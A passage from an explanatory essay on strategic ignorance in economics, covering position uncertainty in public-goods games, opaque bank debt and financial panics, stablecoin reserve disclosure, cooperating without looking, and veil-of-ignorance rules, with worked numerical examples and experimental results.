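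*r* − 1 ≥ *r*/2, or *r* ≥ 2.

The first person sees nobody, so he knows his place, but he gives because otherwise nobody will. For people who each see *m* predecessors, Gallice and Monzón's general condition is

*r* ≥ 2 × (1 + (*m* − 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1)),

which is also *r* ≥ 2 when *m* is 1. Below this bound, nobody gives in any equilibrium.

With ten people and a return of 3, someone who sees a gift gets 2 by giving and 1.5 on average by keeping his unit. But at any return above about 2.73, someone who sees that the person before him kept his unit would rather give, to start the gifts again, so the threat to stop giving isn't believable. Gallice and Monzón solve this by having people forgive some of the time, giving even after they see a unit kept. Here they need to forgive about 7 percent of the time, which raises the payoff from keeping to about 1.75, still less than the 2 from giving.

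Now suppose everyone knows his place in line. If the first nine people have all given, the last gets 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 by keeping his unit and only 2 by giving. He has no successors to influence, so he keeps it. The ninth person knows this, so he has nobody to influence either and also keeps his unit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, so nobody gives and everyone gets nothing instead of 2. Like the forecast in the park, knowing one's place replaces one averaged incentive constraint with several separate ones, and here the last person's constraint fails.

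Seeing more predecessors makes giving harder to sustain. Someone who sees two gifts knows that he isn't first or second, so he has fewer successors to influence on average, and the required return rises to 2.22. Nobody gives if people can see everyone before them, because they can work out their places, or if they see nobody, because they can't influence one another.

Unreliable hints about place do less damage. Suppose each person sees two predecessors and gets a hint about his own place, which is correct with some probability and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other places. With a return of 3, everyone still gives as long as the hints are right at most about 36 percent of the time. If they are right more often, a person told he is last keeps his unit.

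Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, tested the theory on 96 subjects in groups of four, with a return of 3. Each subject could give 10 tokens or keep them. Average gifts were 7.2 tokens when subjects saw one predecessor's choice and didn't know their own position, 6.8 when they saw two choices and didn't know their position, and 5.8 when they saw two and did know it. Not knowing their position raised giving, as predicted. But subjects who knew they were last still gave 60 percent of the time after seeing two gifts, although a selfish player in that position would never give. Only about a quarter of subjects fitted the model, and most of the others were altruists or people who gave if someone before them had.

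A second experiment gave the theory less support. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) had 85 subjects play in groups of five, with payoffs that should have allowed full cooperation. Subjects cooperated about 38 percent of the time after seeing two people cooperate, no more than after seeing two defect. About 30 percent of subjects fitted the model, and most of the rest defected whatever they saw. The experiment had no comparison group in which everyone knew their place, so it doesn't show whether ignorance raised cooperation. Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018), discussed in the same paper, did compare known and unknown places in groups of five. They warned players if anyone had already defected, and found widespread defection whether or not players knew their places.

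## Debt that is easy to trade because nobody inspects it

The people in Gallice and Monzón's line could not find out their place in it. People who accept a bank deposit or a short-term bond as payment could usually find out more about the assets behind it, but they seldom try. Economists call such debt information-insensitive, meaning that its payoff varies so little that it is not worth paying to learn about those assets.

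Gorton and Pennacchi (1990) argued in *Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation* that such debt is useful as money because nobody inspects it. People who know little about a company lose money when they trade its shares with people who know more. If a bank splits the income from its assets into a safe part and a risky part, uninformed people can trade the safe part without that danger. Their model can't explain a crisis because the debt in it carries no risk. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020) extended the argument in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* to debt that is only fairly safe.

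### What inspection is worth

Suppose a seller needs cash now and owns assets that will pay 120 or 40 next year, with equal odds. Neither he nor the buyer knows which it will be, but the buyer can pay an expert to find out before deciding whether to buy.

The value of inspection is the loss she can expect to avoid by it. If she buys the whole asset unseen at its fair price of 80, she loses 40 half the time. Inspection would let her refuse in those cases, so it is worth 20 to her. Now suppose the seller offers her debt with a face value of 50 instead. It pays 50 if the assets do well and 40 if they do badly, so its fair price is 45. She would lose 5 half the time, and inspection is worth only 2.5. For any security that pays *s* and sells at a price *p* no higher than its average payoff,

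value of inspection = average of max(*p* − *s*, 0).

If inspection costs 4, she will inspect the whole asset but not the debt.

The debt is also a smaller purchase, so a fairer comparison is with a 56.25 percent share of the assets, which is also worth 45. The share pays 67.5 or 22.5, and inspecting it is worth 11.25. Dang and colleagues prove that, at any given price, no security with the same average payoff gives a buyer less reason to inspect than debt does. When the assets do badly, the debt holder gets everything they yield, up to the debt's face value, so her loss is as small as possible.

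Inspection is a pure waste in this example because the assets pay the same whether or not anybody looks. It also hurts the seller, since a buyer who inspects the debt will refuse it half the time, when the seller needs the cash just as much. The seller would therefore like inspection to be expensive. If a disclosure rule cut its cost from 4 to 2, the buyer would inspect the debt at a price of 45, and the seller could raise at most 44 without prompting an inspection. If the rule instead revealed the debt's value to everyone at no cost, neither side would have an advantage, but the seller would get 50 or 40 depending on the news, which is the Hirshleifer effect.

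Holmström (2015), in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, finds the same logic in pawnshops, which existed in China by about 650 AD. A pawnbroker and a customer don't have to agree on what a watch is worth. The pawnbroker only needs to be confident that it would sell for more than the loan, and the customer can get it back by repaying the loan.

### When the bad payoff gets worse

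Now suppose the public learns that the assets will pay 20 instead of 40 if they do badly. The debt will pay 50 or 20, so its fair price drops to 35. A buyer at that price would lose 15 half the time, so inspection is worth 7.5 to her. That is more than it costs, so she no longer buys without inspecting.

The seller can prevent inspection by borrowing less. If he sells debt with a face value of 36 for 28, the buyer loses 8 half the time, so inspecting would save her 4 on average, which is exactly what it costs. He could instead let her inspect, but to raise 45 that way he would have to offer a face value of 53 to cover her costs, and half the time she would find that the assets were bad and pay him nothing.

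The news lowers the average value of the assets by an eighth, from 80 to 70, but it cuts the cash he can count on by more than a third, from 45 to 28. Dang and colleagues call this a fire sale because he raises less than his original debt is still worth on average, which is 35.

The paper's own example is more extreme because inspection costs very little. A bank holds debt worth 1 and needs 0.3 in cash to pay its depositors. After bad news, the debt is still worth 0.68, but the bank can borrow only 0.244 against it without prompting inspection. After worse news, the debt is worth 0.4 and the bank can borrow only 0.04. The bank is solvent in both cases, since it owns more than it owes, but it can't raise the 0.3 it needs. A rule that ensures a bank's assets exceed its debts therefore doesn't guarantee that depositors can get their money.

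### Banks that keep secrets

*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) uses the same idea to explain why companies borrow from banks when they could sell shares. In an illustrative example, a saver has 100 now and will need 70 next year. A firm needs 50 now for a project that in two years will return either 150 or nothing, with equal odds. Next year a second saver will arrive with 100 and will need 70 the year after.

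If the first saver buys shares in the firm, he has 50 left and must sell the shares next year to raise the other 20 he needs. By then, experts like the second saver can tell whether the project will fail. If it will, his shares are worthless and he is 20 short. He can always sell them at a fair price, but he doesn't know in advance what that price will be.

A bank can do better by hiding the project's details. It takes the first saver's 100 and lends 50 to the firm. After the second saver deposits her 100, the bank pays the first saver his 70. It still has 80, which covers the second saver's needs even if the project fails. She gets 80 if it fails and 120 if it succeeds, an average of 100, so she is willing to deposit. If she knew the project would fail, she would keep her money at home.

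Inspection is worth 10 to her, because it would save her a loss of 20 half the time. If it costs less than 10, the bank has to reduce her possible loss. If it costs 6, for example, the bank could pay the first saver only 62, or lend the firm only 42. Secrecy therefore costs more when a project is risky or easy to judge, and firms with such projects do better to raise money in the stock market.

*Banks as Secret Keepers* also cites evidence that real banks are opaque. Badertscher, Burks and Easton found that bank shares move when regulators release banks' quarterly reports, even if the bank has already discussed its earnings with investors. In other studies, the confidential findings of government examiners later showed up in the prices of bank shares and bonds. These studies don't show that depositors benefit from the opacity.

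### Booms built on unexamined collateral

Lenders who stop inspecting collateral also stop noticing changes in it. Gorton and Ordoñez (2012) argue in *Collateral Crises* that this can produce a credit boom followed by a crash.

Suppose 100 firms each own a plot of land, and 60 of the plots are worth 100 while the other 40 are worthless. Lenders will lend 50 against any plot they expect to be worth at least 50. While they know which plots are good, only the 60 firms that own them can borrow. Over the years some plots flood and others gain a road, and nobody keeps track. Eventually lenders can't tell the plots apart and value each at the average of 60, so all 100 firms can borrow. If a small piece of bad news then makes lenders start inspecting again, 40 firms lose their credit at once. If the news had come earlier, when lenders had lost track of only half the plots, about 20 firms would have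 lost it.

The boom raises real output while it lasts, because firms with worthless land produce things they otherwise couldn't, so Gorton and Ordoñez don't recommend inspecting everything. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), they say a social planner would produce more information than private lenders do but would not always want to eliminate the fragility.

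### Evidence from panics

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks and funds traded large amounts of highly rated debt that depended on American home loans. Holmström reproduces a chart by Perraudin and Wu of the prices paid for some of this debt. Prices stayed close to what a standard valuation model predicted until June 2007, when two funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns got into trouble, and then scattered widely. If traders had all simply learned from the news that the debt was worth less, prices should have settled at a lower level. The scatter suggests that traders had begun to rely on their own research. The chart doesn't show how much of the later collapse this caused, and Holmström says that forced sales and links between banks soon made the causes hard to separate.

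Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *The Information View of Financial Crises*, add that lenders in these markets should respond to shocks more by lending less or asking for more collateral than by changing the price. The seller in the example made this kind of adjustment when he cut the face value of his debt from 50 to 36.

In the second half of the nineteenth century, American bankers deliberately hid information during panics. Many cities had a clearing house, an association through which banks settled cheques, which normally published some figures for each member bank. In a panic, it stopped publishing them and issued loan certificates that all its members jointly guaranteed. It resumed publication once the certificates traded at face value again. While the figures were withheld, depositors couldn't pick out the weakest bank, but they also had less reason to, since the other banks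 were supporting it. We therefore can't tell how much the secrecy would have helped without the guarantee.

Central banks can also use secrecy by lending to troubled banks without naming them. *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2020) argues that such loans discourage runs on all banks by raising the average quality of the assets that people believe banks hold. The stigma of borrowing helps keep the loans secret, because banks don't want to reveal that they have borrowed. The central bank can stop too many banks from using the loans by lending less against each asset.

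### Stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe downturn. Regulators face the same question in practice when they decide whether to publish the results, and the two episodes Holmström compares ended very differently.

In the United States, the government had put new capital into the largest banks, and Holmström credits the published stress tests with helping to restore confidence. In Europe in 2011, the tests didn't consider a Greek default and so found implausibly small shortfalls. Regulators then released detailed figures so that investors could work out the losses themselves. This didn't calm the markets, and Holmström thinks it may have contributed to the later rise in European governments' borrowing costs. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, did calm the markets by promising to do "whatever it takes" to save the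 euro, without giving any figures that investors could check.

However, the Americans also had money to cover the shortfalls they found, and Holmström accepts that Europe may not have had enough. His comparison is better evidence that disclosure without a rescue is dangerous than that secrecy works. He suggests publishing less in bad times and more in good times, when the failure of one imprudent bank won't start a panic. But investors who understand this policy will treat a sudden silence as bad news.

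Holmström argues more broadly against applying the rules of the stock market to the market for short-term debt. Investors trade shares to spread risk, so they need accurate prices, whereas they hold short-term debt so that they don't have to think about its price. More public information can even widen the knowledge gap between traders, because experts understand it better than others do. He still favours higher capital requirements and regular stress tests, and he doesn't want regulators to know less. He also admits that opacity makes panics worse when they happen.

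### What opacity hides

The seller in the first example couldn't change his assets, so inspection benefited only the buyer. A bank can change its assets, and it has a reason to do so if nobody is looking. Suppose the seller has sold his debt for 45 and then swaps the assets for others that are equally likely to pay 160 or nothing. Their average value is still 80, but the debt now pays 50 or nothing. Its value therefore drops from 45 to 25, while the average amount left for the seller rises from 35 to 55, a gain of 20 at the lender's expense. If lenders could foresee the swap, they would charge for it or refuse to lend, and that threat would discourage him.

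This is the main complaint of the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, whose book *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) argues that banks' heavy borrowing lets them gamble at other people's expense. They want banks to raise far more of their money from shareholders, who would bear the losses. This would also reduce the need for secrecy. After the bad news in the example, a bank that owed its depositors 28 could repay them all with new loans without anyone inspecting its assets, but a bank that owed them 45 couldn't, even though its assets would still be worth 70 on average.

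Holmström replies that making debt safer reduces the amount of it, and that it is unclear how to compare a smaller amount of safer debt with a larger amount of riskier debt. In the example, the bank gives up 17 in deposits in ordinary times to avoid a run in bad times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how useful the extra deposits are and how much a run harms everyone else. A banker making this choice will tend to ignore the harm to others.

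Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden, in comments published with Holmström's paper, objects that danger comes from when debt falls due as well as from information. Short-term debt falls due all at once, so its holders regularly decide whether to leave their whole investment in place, which is 20 times the yearly interest if the rate is 5 percent. A bond that paid interest forever and never fell due would give holders just as little reason to inspect it, but they couldn't start a run. On this view, a bank could become safer by borrowing for longer, whether or not it published more information.

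### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, gives both sides some support. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and its equity was only about $16 billion. It disclosed the loss in its accounts but, as the rules allowed, did not subtract it from its capital. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, yet most depositors stayed.

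On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Dang and colleagues' theory predicts this abrupt change from trust to alarm when public news makes inspection worthwhile.

But the case is a weak argument for secrecy, because the bank's losses were real and had wiped out most of its equity. Secrecy might have postponed the run, but the bank could have lost more in the meantime. If the losses had counted against its capital from the start, regulators or shareholders might have forced the bank to act while the losses were still small. The case also shows that disclosure has limits, since the figures had been public for months and few depositors had acted on them. People with current accounts have little wish to study a bank's bond portfolio,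 and the accounts are convenient because they don't have to.

The authorities stopped the panic by making it pointless to inspect the banks. On 12 March the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered to lend other banks up to the face value of their bonds, and planned to name the borrowers only a year after the programme closed.

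### Stablecoin reserves

The same weekend also tested stablecoins, a newer kind of money. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer backs with reserves and promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank. Even if Circle had lost all of it, each token would still have had about 92 cents behind it. USDC's price fell below 88 cents, then returned to a dollar after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

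Holders who needed cash at once got less than the tokens were worth even on pessimistic assumptions, just as the seller could raise only 28 on debt worth 35. Part of the discount compensated buyers for waiting, since banks were closed and Circle couldn't redeem tokens normally. Tether, the issuer of the largest stablecoin, had long revealed less about its reserves than Circle, and its token kept its value that weekend. But Tether also said it had no money at the failed bank, so secrecy may not be what protected it.

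The US GENIUS Act, passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold safer reserves and disclose more about them. It limits reserves mainly to cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt and similar assets, and requires issuers to publish their holdings every month. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule under the act on 21 October. The act and the rule both take effect on 18 January 2027.

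The OCC's February proposal would give issuers until the last day of each month to publish a report on their reserves as of the end of the previous month, according to Orrick's *OCC Proposes Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act* (2026). An accounting firm would examine each report, and an issuer with too little in reserve would have to stop issuing new tokens. Dechert's *GENIUS Act* adds that issuers could withdraw surplus reserves only once a month, when they published the report.

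Regulators would see much more than the public. KPMG reports that under a June proposal, issuers would file a confidential report on their reserves every week and a public one every quarter. The weekly form would also cover the token's largest holders, according to *OCC Proposes Weekly and Quarterly Reports for Stablecoin Issuers*. The OCC has since revised both forms, and *OCC Finalizes Weekly and Quarterly Reporting Forms for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the first weekly reporting date, if the White House budget office approves.

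Confidential weekly reports let the regulator catch an issuer that takes too much risk, which partly answers the critics, without giving holders a weekly reason to run. The monthly reports should do little harm as long as the reserves are safe, because holders would gain almost nothing by inspecting short-term government debt.

The weak point is the money that issuers keep in banks. On the February timetable, the newest public figures would always be one to two months old, so on the night Silicon Valley Bank failed, holders would have had reserve figures from the end of January. They would still have had to ask the issuer which banks held its money. The proposal addressed this risk more directly by suggesting that an issuer keep no more than half of the reserves it needs for daily withdrawals at any one institution, either as a firm limit or as one way to meet a looser standard.

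## Choosing not to inspect a counterpart or a temptation

Buyers of safe debt don't inspect it because inspection costs more than it is worth to them. People sometimes also choose not to find out something they could learn for free and would benefit from knowing, because an observer will trust them more for not looking. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives this example and explains the reaction with a model called the envelope game.

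### The envelope game

Suppose a jeweller hires a courier to deliver sealed parcels that all look alike. Nine in ten contain cheap goods, and the rest contain valuable ones. The courier earns 1 for each delivery, but he could get 2 by stealing a cheap parcel or 30 by stealing a valuable one. The jeweller gains 1 from each delivery and loses 40 from any theft, mostly because customers leave her. After each delivery there is a 90 percent chance that she will have another parcel for him, so honest work is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to him, including today's fee.

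The courier can open a parcel before deciding what to do with it, but this breaks the seal, and the jeweller will find out. If she dismisses him only for theft, he opens every parcel. He delivers the cheap ones, because 2 is less than 10, and steals the first valuable one, because 30 is more than 10. She would lose 3.1 per parcel on average, so she doesn't hire him, and both get nothing.

Now suppose she also dismisses him for breaking a seal. Once he has opened a parcel, he will lose the job anyway, so he may as well steal the contents. Opening parcels therefore earns him 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 on average, less than the 10 he expects from leaving the seals intact. He delivers every parcel unopened, and she expects to earn 10 too.

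In general, let *a* be the reward for cooperating, *w* the chance of another round, and *p* the chance that the temptation is low. The low and high temptations are *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ. A partner who doesn't look can be trustworthy if

*p* × *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₕ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*),

whereas one who looks can be trustworthy only if

*c*ₕ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*).

Not looking matters when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest one.

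Outside this range, seals make no difference. If the chance of another parcel were 97 percent, the job would be worth 33 and the courier would deliver even a valuable parcel he had opened. If more than two parcels in seven were valuable, stealing blindly would pay more than 10, so a seal wouldn't protect them. Theft also has to cost the jeweller enough to matter. If a theft cost her only 5, she would still make money from a courier who stole the valuable parcels.

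A courier who opens a jeweller's parcel but still delivers it has not yet harmed her. She dismisses him because she expects him to steal when he finds something more valuable. If no courier ever broke a seal, she would gain nothing by checking the seals, but Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance of a courier looking gives her a reason to check.

They also simulated populations in which successful behaviour spreads, without assuming that anybody understands why it works. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, while others ended up with no cooperation. Cooperating without looking lasts only if enough people care whether others look. In the courier's case, at least 63 percent of jewellers must dismiss couriers for broken seals, since otherwise couriers gain on average by opening parcels.

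Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain why people dislike friends who keep count of favours and why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship. These examples fit the model but don't rule out other explanations. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extended the idea to people who deal with each other only once.

### Experiments on uncalculating help

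Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, subjects could check the exact cost of cooperating before deciding. In the other, the researchers timed how long subjects spent considering the cost. In both, subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so were trusted more and were more trustworthy.

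Later evidence is mixed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, including this one. With 1,826 observations instead of the original 735, they found a significantly smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant. They retested only one result from each paper, so the failure doesn't cover all of Jordan and colleagues' findings.

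Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a similar experiment with 1,306 pairs. Player A had 10 pence and heard that one person had entrusted money to another and got nothing back. A could pay to give the victim 15 pence, knowing only that this would cost between nothing and 10 pence, or could check the exact cost before deciding. Player B then decided how much of a separate 10 pence to entrust to A, and in half of the pairs could base this on whether A had checked. The researchers tripled the amount B entrusted, and A chose what share to return. In a second experiment, A could pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim.

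| | Helping the victim | Punishing the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A checked the cost when B couldn't see this | 78% | 67% |
| A checked the cost when B could see this | 69% | 54% |
| Share B sent if A acted without checking | 63.4% | 48.8% |
| Share B sent if A checked, then acted | 60.6% | 51.5% |
| Share A returned after acting without checking | 48.7% | 46.1% |
| Share A returned after checking, then acting | 43.5% | 43.8% |

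People checked less often when others could see them do it. Helpers who hadn't checked also returned significantly more, so not checking was a real sign of trustworthiness. But observers sent them only slightly more than they sent helpers who had checked, and the difference wasn't significant in the whole sample. Among those who understood the instructions well, it doubled to 5.6 percentage points and became significant. Among punishers, neither the amounts sent nor the amounts returned differed significantly between those who had checked and those who hadn't.

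The extra trust, even after tripling, was worth less than a penny to a helper, while checking could save him up to 10 pence. This may be why most people checked even when B could see it. The experiment also had no rare, very large temptation, the case in which the envelope game predicts that looking matters most.

### Not asking why someone failed

The courier avoids learning about his own temptation. An employer may also do better by not learning about a worker. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that if an employer can find out about a worker's performance more easily, she may find it harder to commit to a threat, and the worker may then have less reason to work.

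For example, suppose a landlord has two jobs for a builder. Each is worth 100 to her if he finishes it, and she pays him 40 for each whether he finishes or not. Half of all builders are skilled, and each builder knows whether he is. On the first job, a skilled builder finishes nine times in ten if he works hard and never if he idles. An unskilled builder never finishes it. Hard work costs the builder 10. The landlord will supervise the second job herself, so any skilled builder will work hard and finish it.

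If skilled builders normally work hard and the first job fails, there is only a one-in-eleven chance that this builder is skilled but unlucky. The landlord therefore replaces him with a newcomer, who is worth 10 to her on average after his fee. A skilled builder works hard on the first job because he doesn't want to lose the second.

Finding out whether the failed builder is skilled would be worth about 4.5 to the landlord, because she could then keep him if he was skilled but unlucky. If it costs more than that, she doesn't investigate and her threat stands. If it costs less, she will investigate, and a skilled builder knows that she will keep him even if he has idled, since he is worth 60 to her on the second job, so he idles on the first. She foresees this and doesn't offer anyone the first job. Her expected profit falls from 37.5 to 10, and builders lose a fee.

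The landlord does best to dismiss an average builder who fails, but not a skilled one. She would have no problem if she could commit to dismissing anyone who failed. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) note that being able to observe more never makes a contract worse if the parties can commit not to renegotiate it. Without that commitment, being able to observe more can make the contract worse.

Keeping a distance is a substitute for commitment. A company usually knows less about an outside supplier's troubles than about its own workshop's, so it may find a threat against the supplier easier to carry out. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, showed that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can also give a worker stronger incentives to reveal what he privately knows.

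Whole communities may refuse to accept excuses. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models observers who judge people by whether they contributed to a common effort, although some who didn't may have had a good reason. When observers are unsure of someone's loyalty, they may demand a burdensome display even if he claims a legitimate excuse. The public benefit of contributing doesn't appear in any of the model's equilibrium conditions, so people may keep up such displays even if the displays help nobody.

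### Ignorance that others can see

The courier benefits from not looking only because the jeweller can see that the seal is intact. If he learned to reseal parcels perfectly and she kept employing him, he could open every parcel and steal the first valuable one, earning an average total of 20.5 instead of 10. She knows this, so she would stop hiring him even if he promised not to look, and so he would be willing to pay for a seal he couldn't repair.

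The seal doesn't have to be perfect. If the jeweller dismisses him whenever she spots a resealed parcel, she needs to spot only about one in four to make looking inside unprofitable for him.

Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can secretly look at the costs of cooperating. They argue that this is realistic in some settings because people who weigh costs tend to hesitate, ask revealing questions or even blush. But they acknowledge that nobody has ruled out that people can learn to display love while still attending to its costs. If looking is easy and secret, as it might be for a program that can simulate another, a partner's apparent ignorance is no reason to trust them.

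Ignorance also has to last until the person has acted. A courier who leaves the seal alone at first can still break it later, and once he has looked, he can't prove he has forgotten what he saw. The landlord faces a similar problem because she most wants to investigate after the builder has failed. By then the builder has decided whether to work, so her threat can no longer influence him. She therefore has to make investigation difficult before the job starts.

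### Not looking at harm to others

People can also use ignorance as an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked subjects to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, subjects knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, while taking $5 would give that person $5. About three quarters took the $5. In another version, there was an even chance that the other person's payoffs were swapped, and subjects could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent didn't click. When taking $6 did leave the other person with $1, fewer than four in ten subjects took the $5.

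A fair-minded person who clicks can always leave the other person with $5 and will earn $5.50 on average. Someone who takes $6 without clicking leaves the other person with $3 on average. Staying ignorant therefore earns him 50 cents more and costs the other person $2.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When subjects could avoid the information, 40 percent did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when subjects received it automatically. Some of the 40 percent may have been inattentive. But people who chose to look were more generous than people who got the information automatically, which suggests that many people who would rather be selfish prefer not to know.

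The courier and these subjects both turn down free information, but they differ in who loses by it. The courier gives up his chance of stealing something worth 30, which benefits the jeweller who relies on him. The subjects' choice harms someone who has no say in it. The landlord's case is less clear, because one in ten skilled builders who work hard will lose the second job through bad luck. But those builders also benefit from her policy, since without it she wouldn't offer them the first job.

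Hoffman and colleagues apply a similar test to politicians. We want them to ignore harm to themselves, such as losing an election, but to consider how many people will die if they invade a country. The researchers also suggest that if their model explains moral taboos, people who support a ban on euthanasia without weighing the ban's harms may earn trust while the rest of society bears those harms.

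Concern for reputation doesn't reliably make people look at the harm they do. In another of their experiments, Engeler and Raihani told subjects what it would cost them to punish the cheat and let them check how much the punishment would hurt him. The researchers expected more people to check when others could see, but found no significant difference in the full sample. Among those who understood the instructions well, 64 percent checked when others could see and 75 percent when they couldn't. Observers sent slightly more money to punishers who had checked, but the difference wasn't significant.

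## Rules agreed before anyone knows their own position

A veil of ignorance is real or imagined ignorance of one's own position when choosing a rule. Philosophers imagine it to work out which rules are fair, while economists and lawyers look for real cases in which it gets selfish people to agree. People who settle a rule early often can't yet know their positions. For example, two market sellers can agree on how to split the rent as long as they haven't drawn lots for their pitches. Unlike a thought experiment, which only has to persuade, a real agreement has to hold after people learn where they stand.

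### Equal odds or the worst position

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a fair rule is one a self-interested person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in society. That person would pick the rule with the highest average utility.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), assumed a thicker veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that his imagined choosers don't know their class, abilities or even psychological dispositions. They also can't estimate the probability of ending up in any position. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst off, a condition he called the difference principle.

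Suppose a society of three equally large groups must choose one of three rules. Incomes are in thousands, and everyone has the same logarithmic utility as the farmers.

| Rule | Worst-off third | Middle third | Best-off third | Average income | Certain income worth the same as equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 34.2 |
| B | 18 | 40 | 80 | 46 | 38.6 |
| C | 20 | 28 | 36 | 28 | 27.2 |

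Rule A has the highest average income, but Harsanyi's chooser prefers B because he dislikes the risk of getting only 10. The difference principle selects C.

Harsanyi thought it irrational to look only at the worst outcome. That rule favors C over B, even though moving from B to C gives the worst-off group 2 and takes 12 and 44 from the others. In 1975 he pointed out that anyone who lived by such a rule would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) quotes a related objection from the philosopher R. M. Hare. People insure their houses against fire to rule out a calamity, which is a good reason to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, but not to keep raising it however much everyone else loses.

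Rawls replied that the choosers have no grounds for assuming equal odds. They choose only once, for their whole lives, so they can't expect good luck to make up for bad. They must also be able to keep the agreement wherever they end up, which may be too much to ask of someone who gets 10 under A so that others can have 100. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and a dislike of risk and ambiguity. Attitudes to risk explain part of the gap, since a person who disliked risk strongly enough would choose C even at equal odds.

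### Agreeing before the cards are dealt

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that real people, who know who they are, may still choose a constitution fairly impartially, because it will govern so many future decisions that they can't tell which side of each one they will be on. They compared this to card players settling the rules before the deal.

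In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule distinguishes the uncertainty that real legislators face from the kind Rawls imagined. Rawls's chooser knows how a rule will treat persons A and B but not which of them she is. A real legislator usually knows that she is A, but may not know whether the rule will favour A or B.

Suppose two parties each expect to win half of all elections. The winner can take 10 from the loser's supporters by a method that costs them 14. Over many terms, each party then loses an average of

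½ × 14 − ½ × 10 = 2 per term.

Both parties would sign a constitutional ban before the next election. The ban works like the farmers' contract. The party in power gives up 10, and the party out of power avoids a loss of 14.

After the election, the winner would gain 10 by breaking the ban. If a breach ended the ban for good, the winner would comply only if it valued the next term at least 83 percent as much as the present one. A party that expected to win more than 58 percent of elections wouldn't want the ban at all. The agreement therefore needs something that binds the winner, such as a court it can't overrule or an amendment procedure it can't complete alone.

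Vermeule finds several devices in American constitutional law that create this kind of uncertainty for officials. Congress can't punish acts that were legal when committed, so it has to write criminal laws before it knows who will break them. General wording alone wouldn't create this uncertainty, because a legislator voting to punish everyone who has ever stolen already knows whether he has. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after an election, so members who vote for a raise may not be in office to receive it. Judges who expect a ruling to stand for decades can't foresee whom it will help.

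These devices also deprive officials of information that would help them decide well, and Vermeule adds that officials who can't gain from a decision may not bother to make one. He thinks this loss of motivation helps explain why the US Constitution applies more of these devices to Congress than to the president, since the framers feared that Congress would do too much.

Even a rule that people agreed on before they knew whom it would favor can cause trouble later, because those who know what it would do for them can exploit any ambiguity. In 1886 Senator John Sherman recommended a bill on counting presidential votes, arguing that neither party could yet gain from it. The resulting Electoral Count Act was vague about what counted as a valid objection, and in January 2021 Republicans in Congress used that provision to challenge the results from Arizona and Pennsylvania. Both challenges failed,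 and in 2022 Congress narrowed the permitted grounds for objecting.

### What people choose behind a veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer had groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland choose a principle for dividing income. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In most versions, the chosen principle determined which of several income distributions applied, and each student then received an income from it at random.

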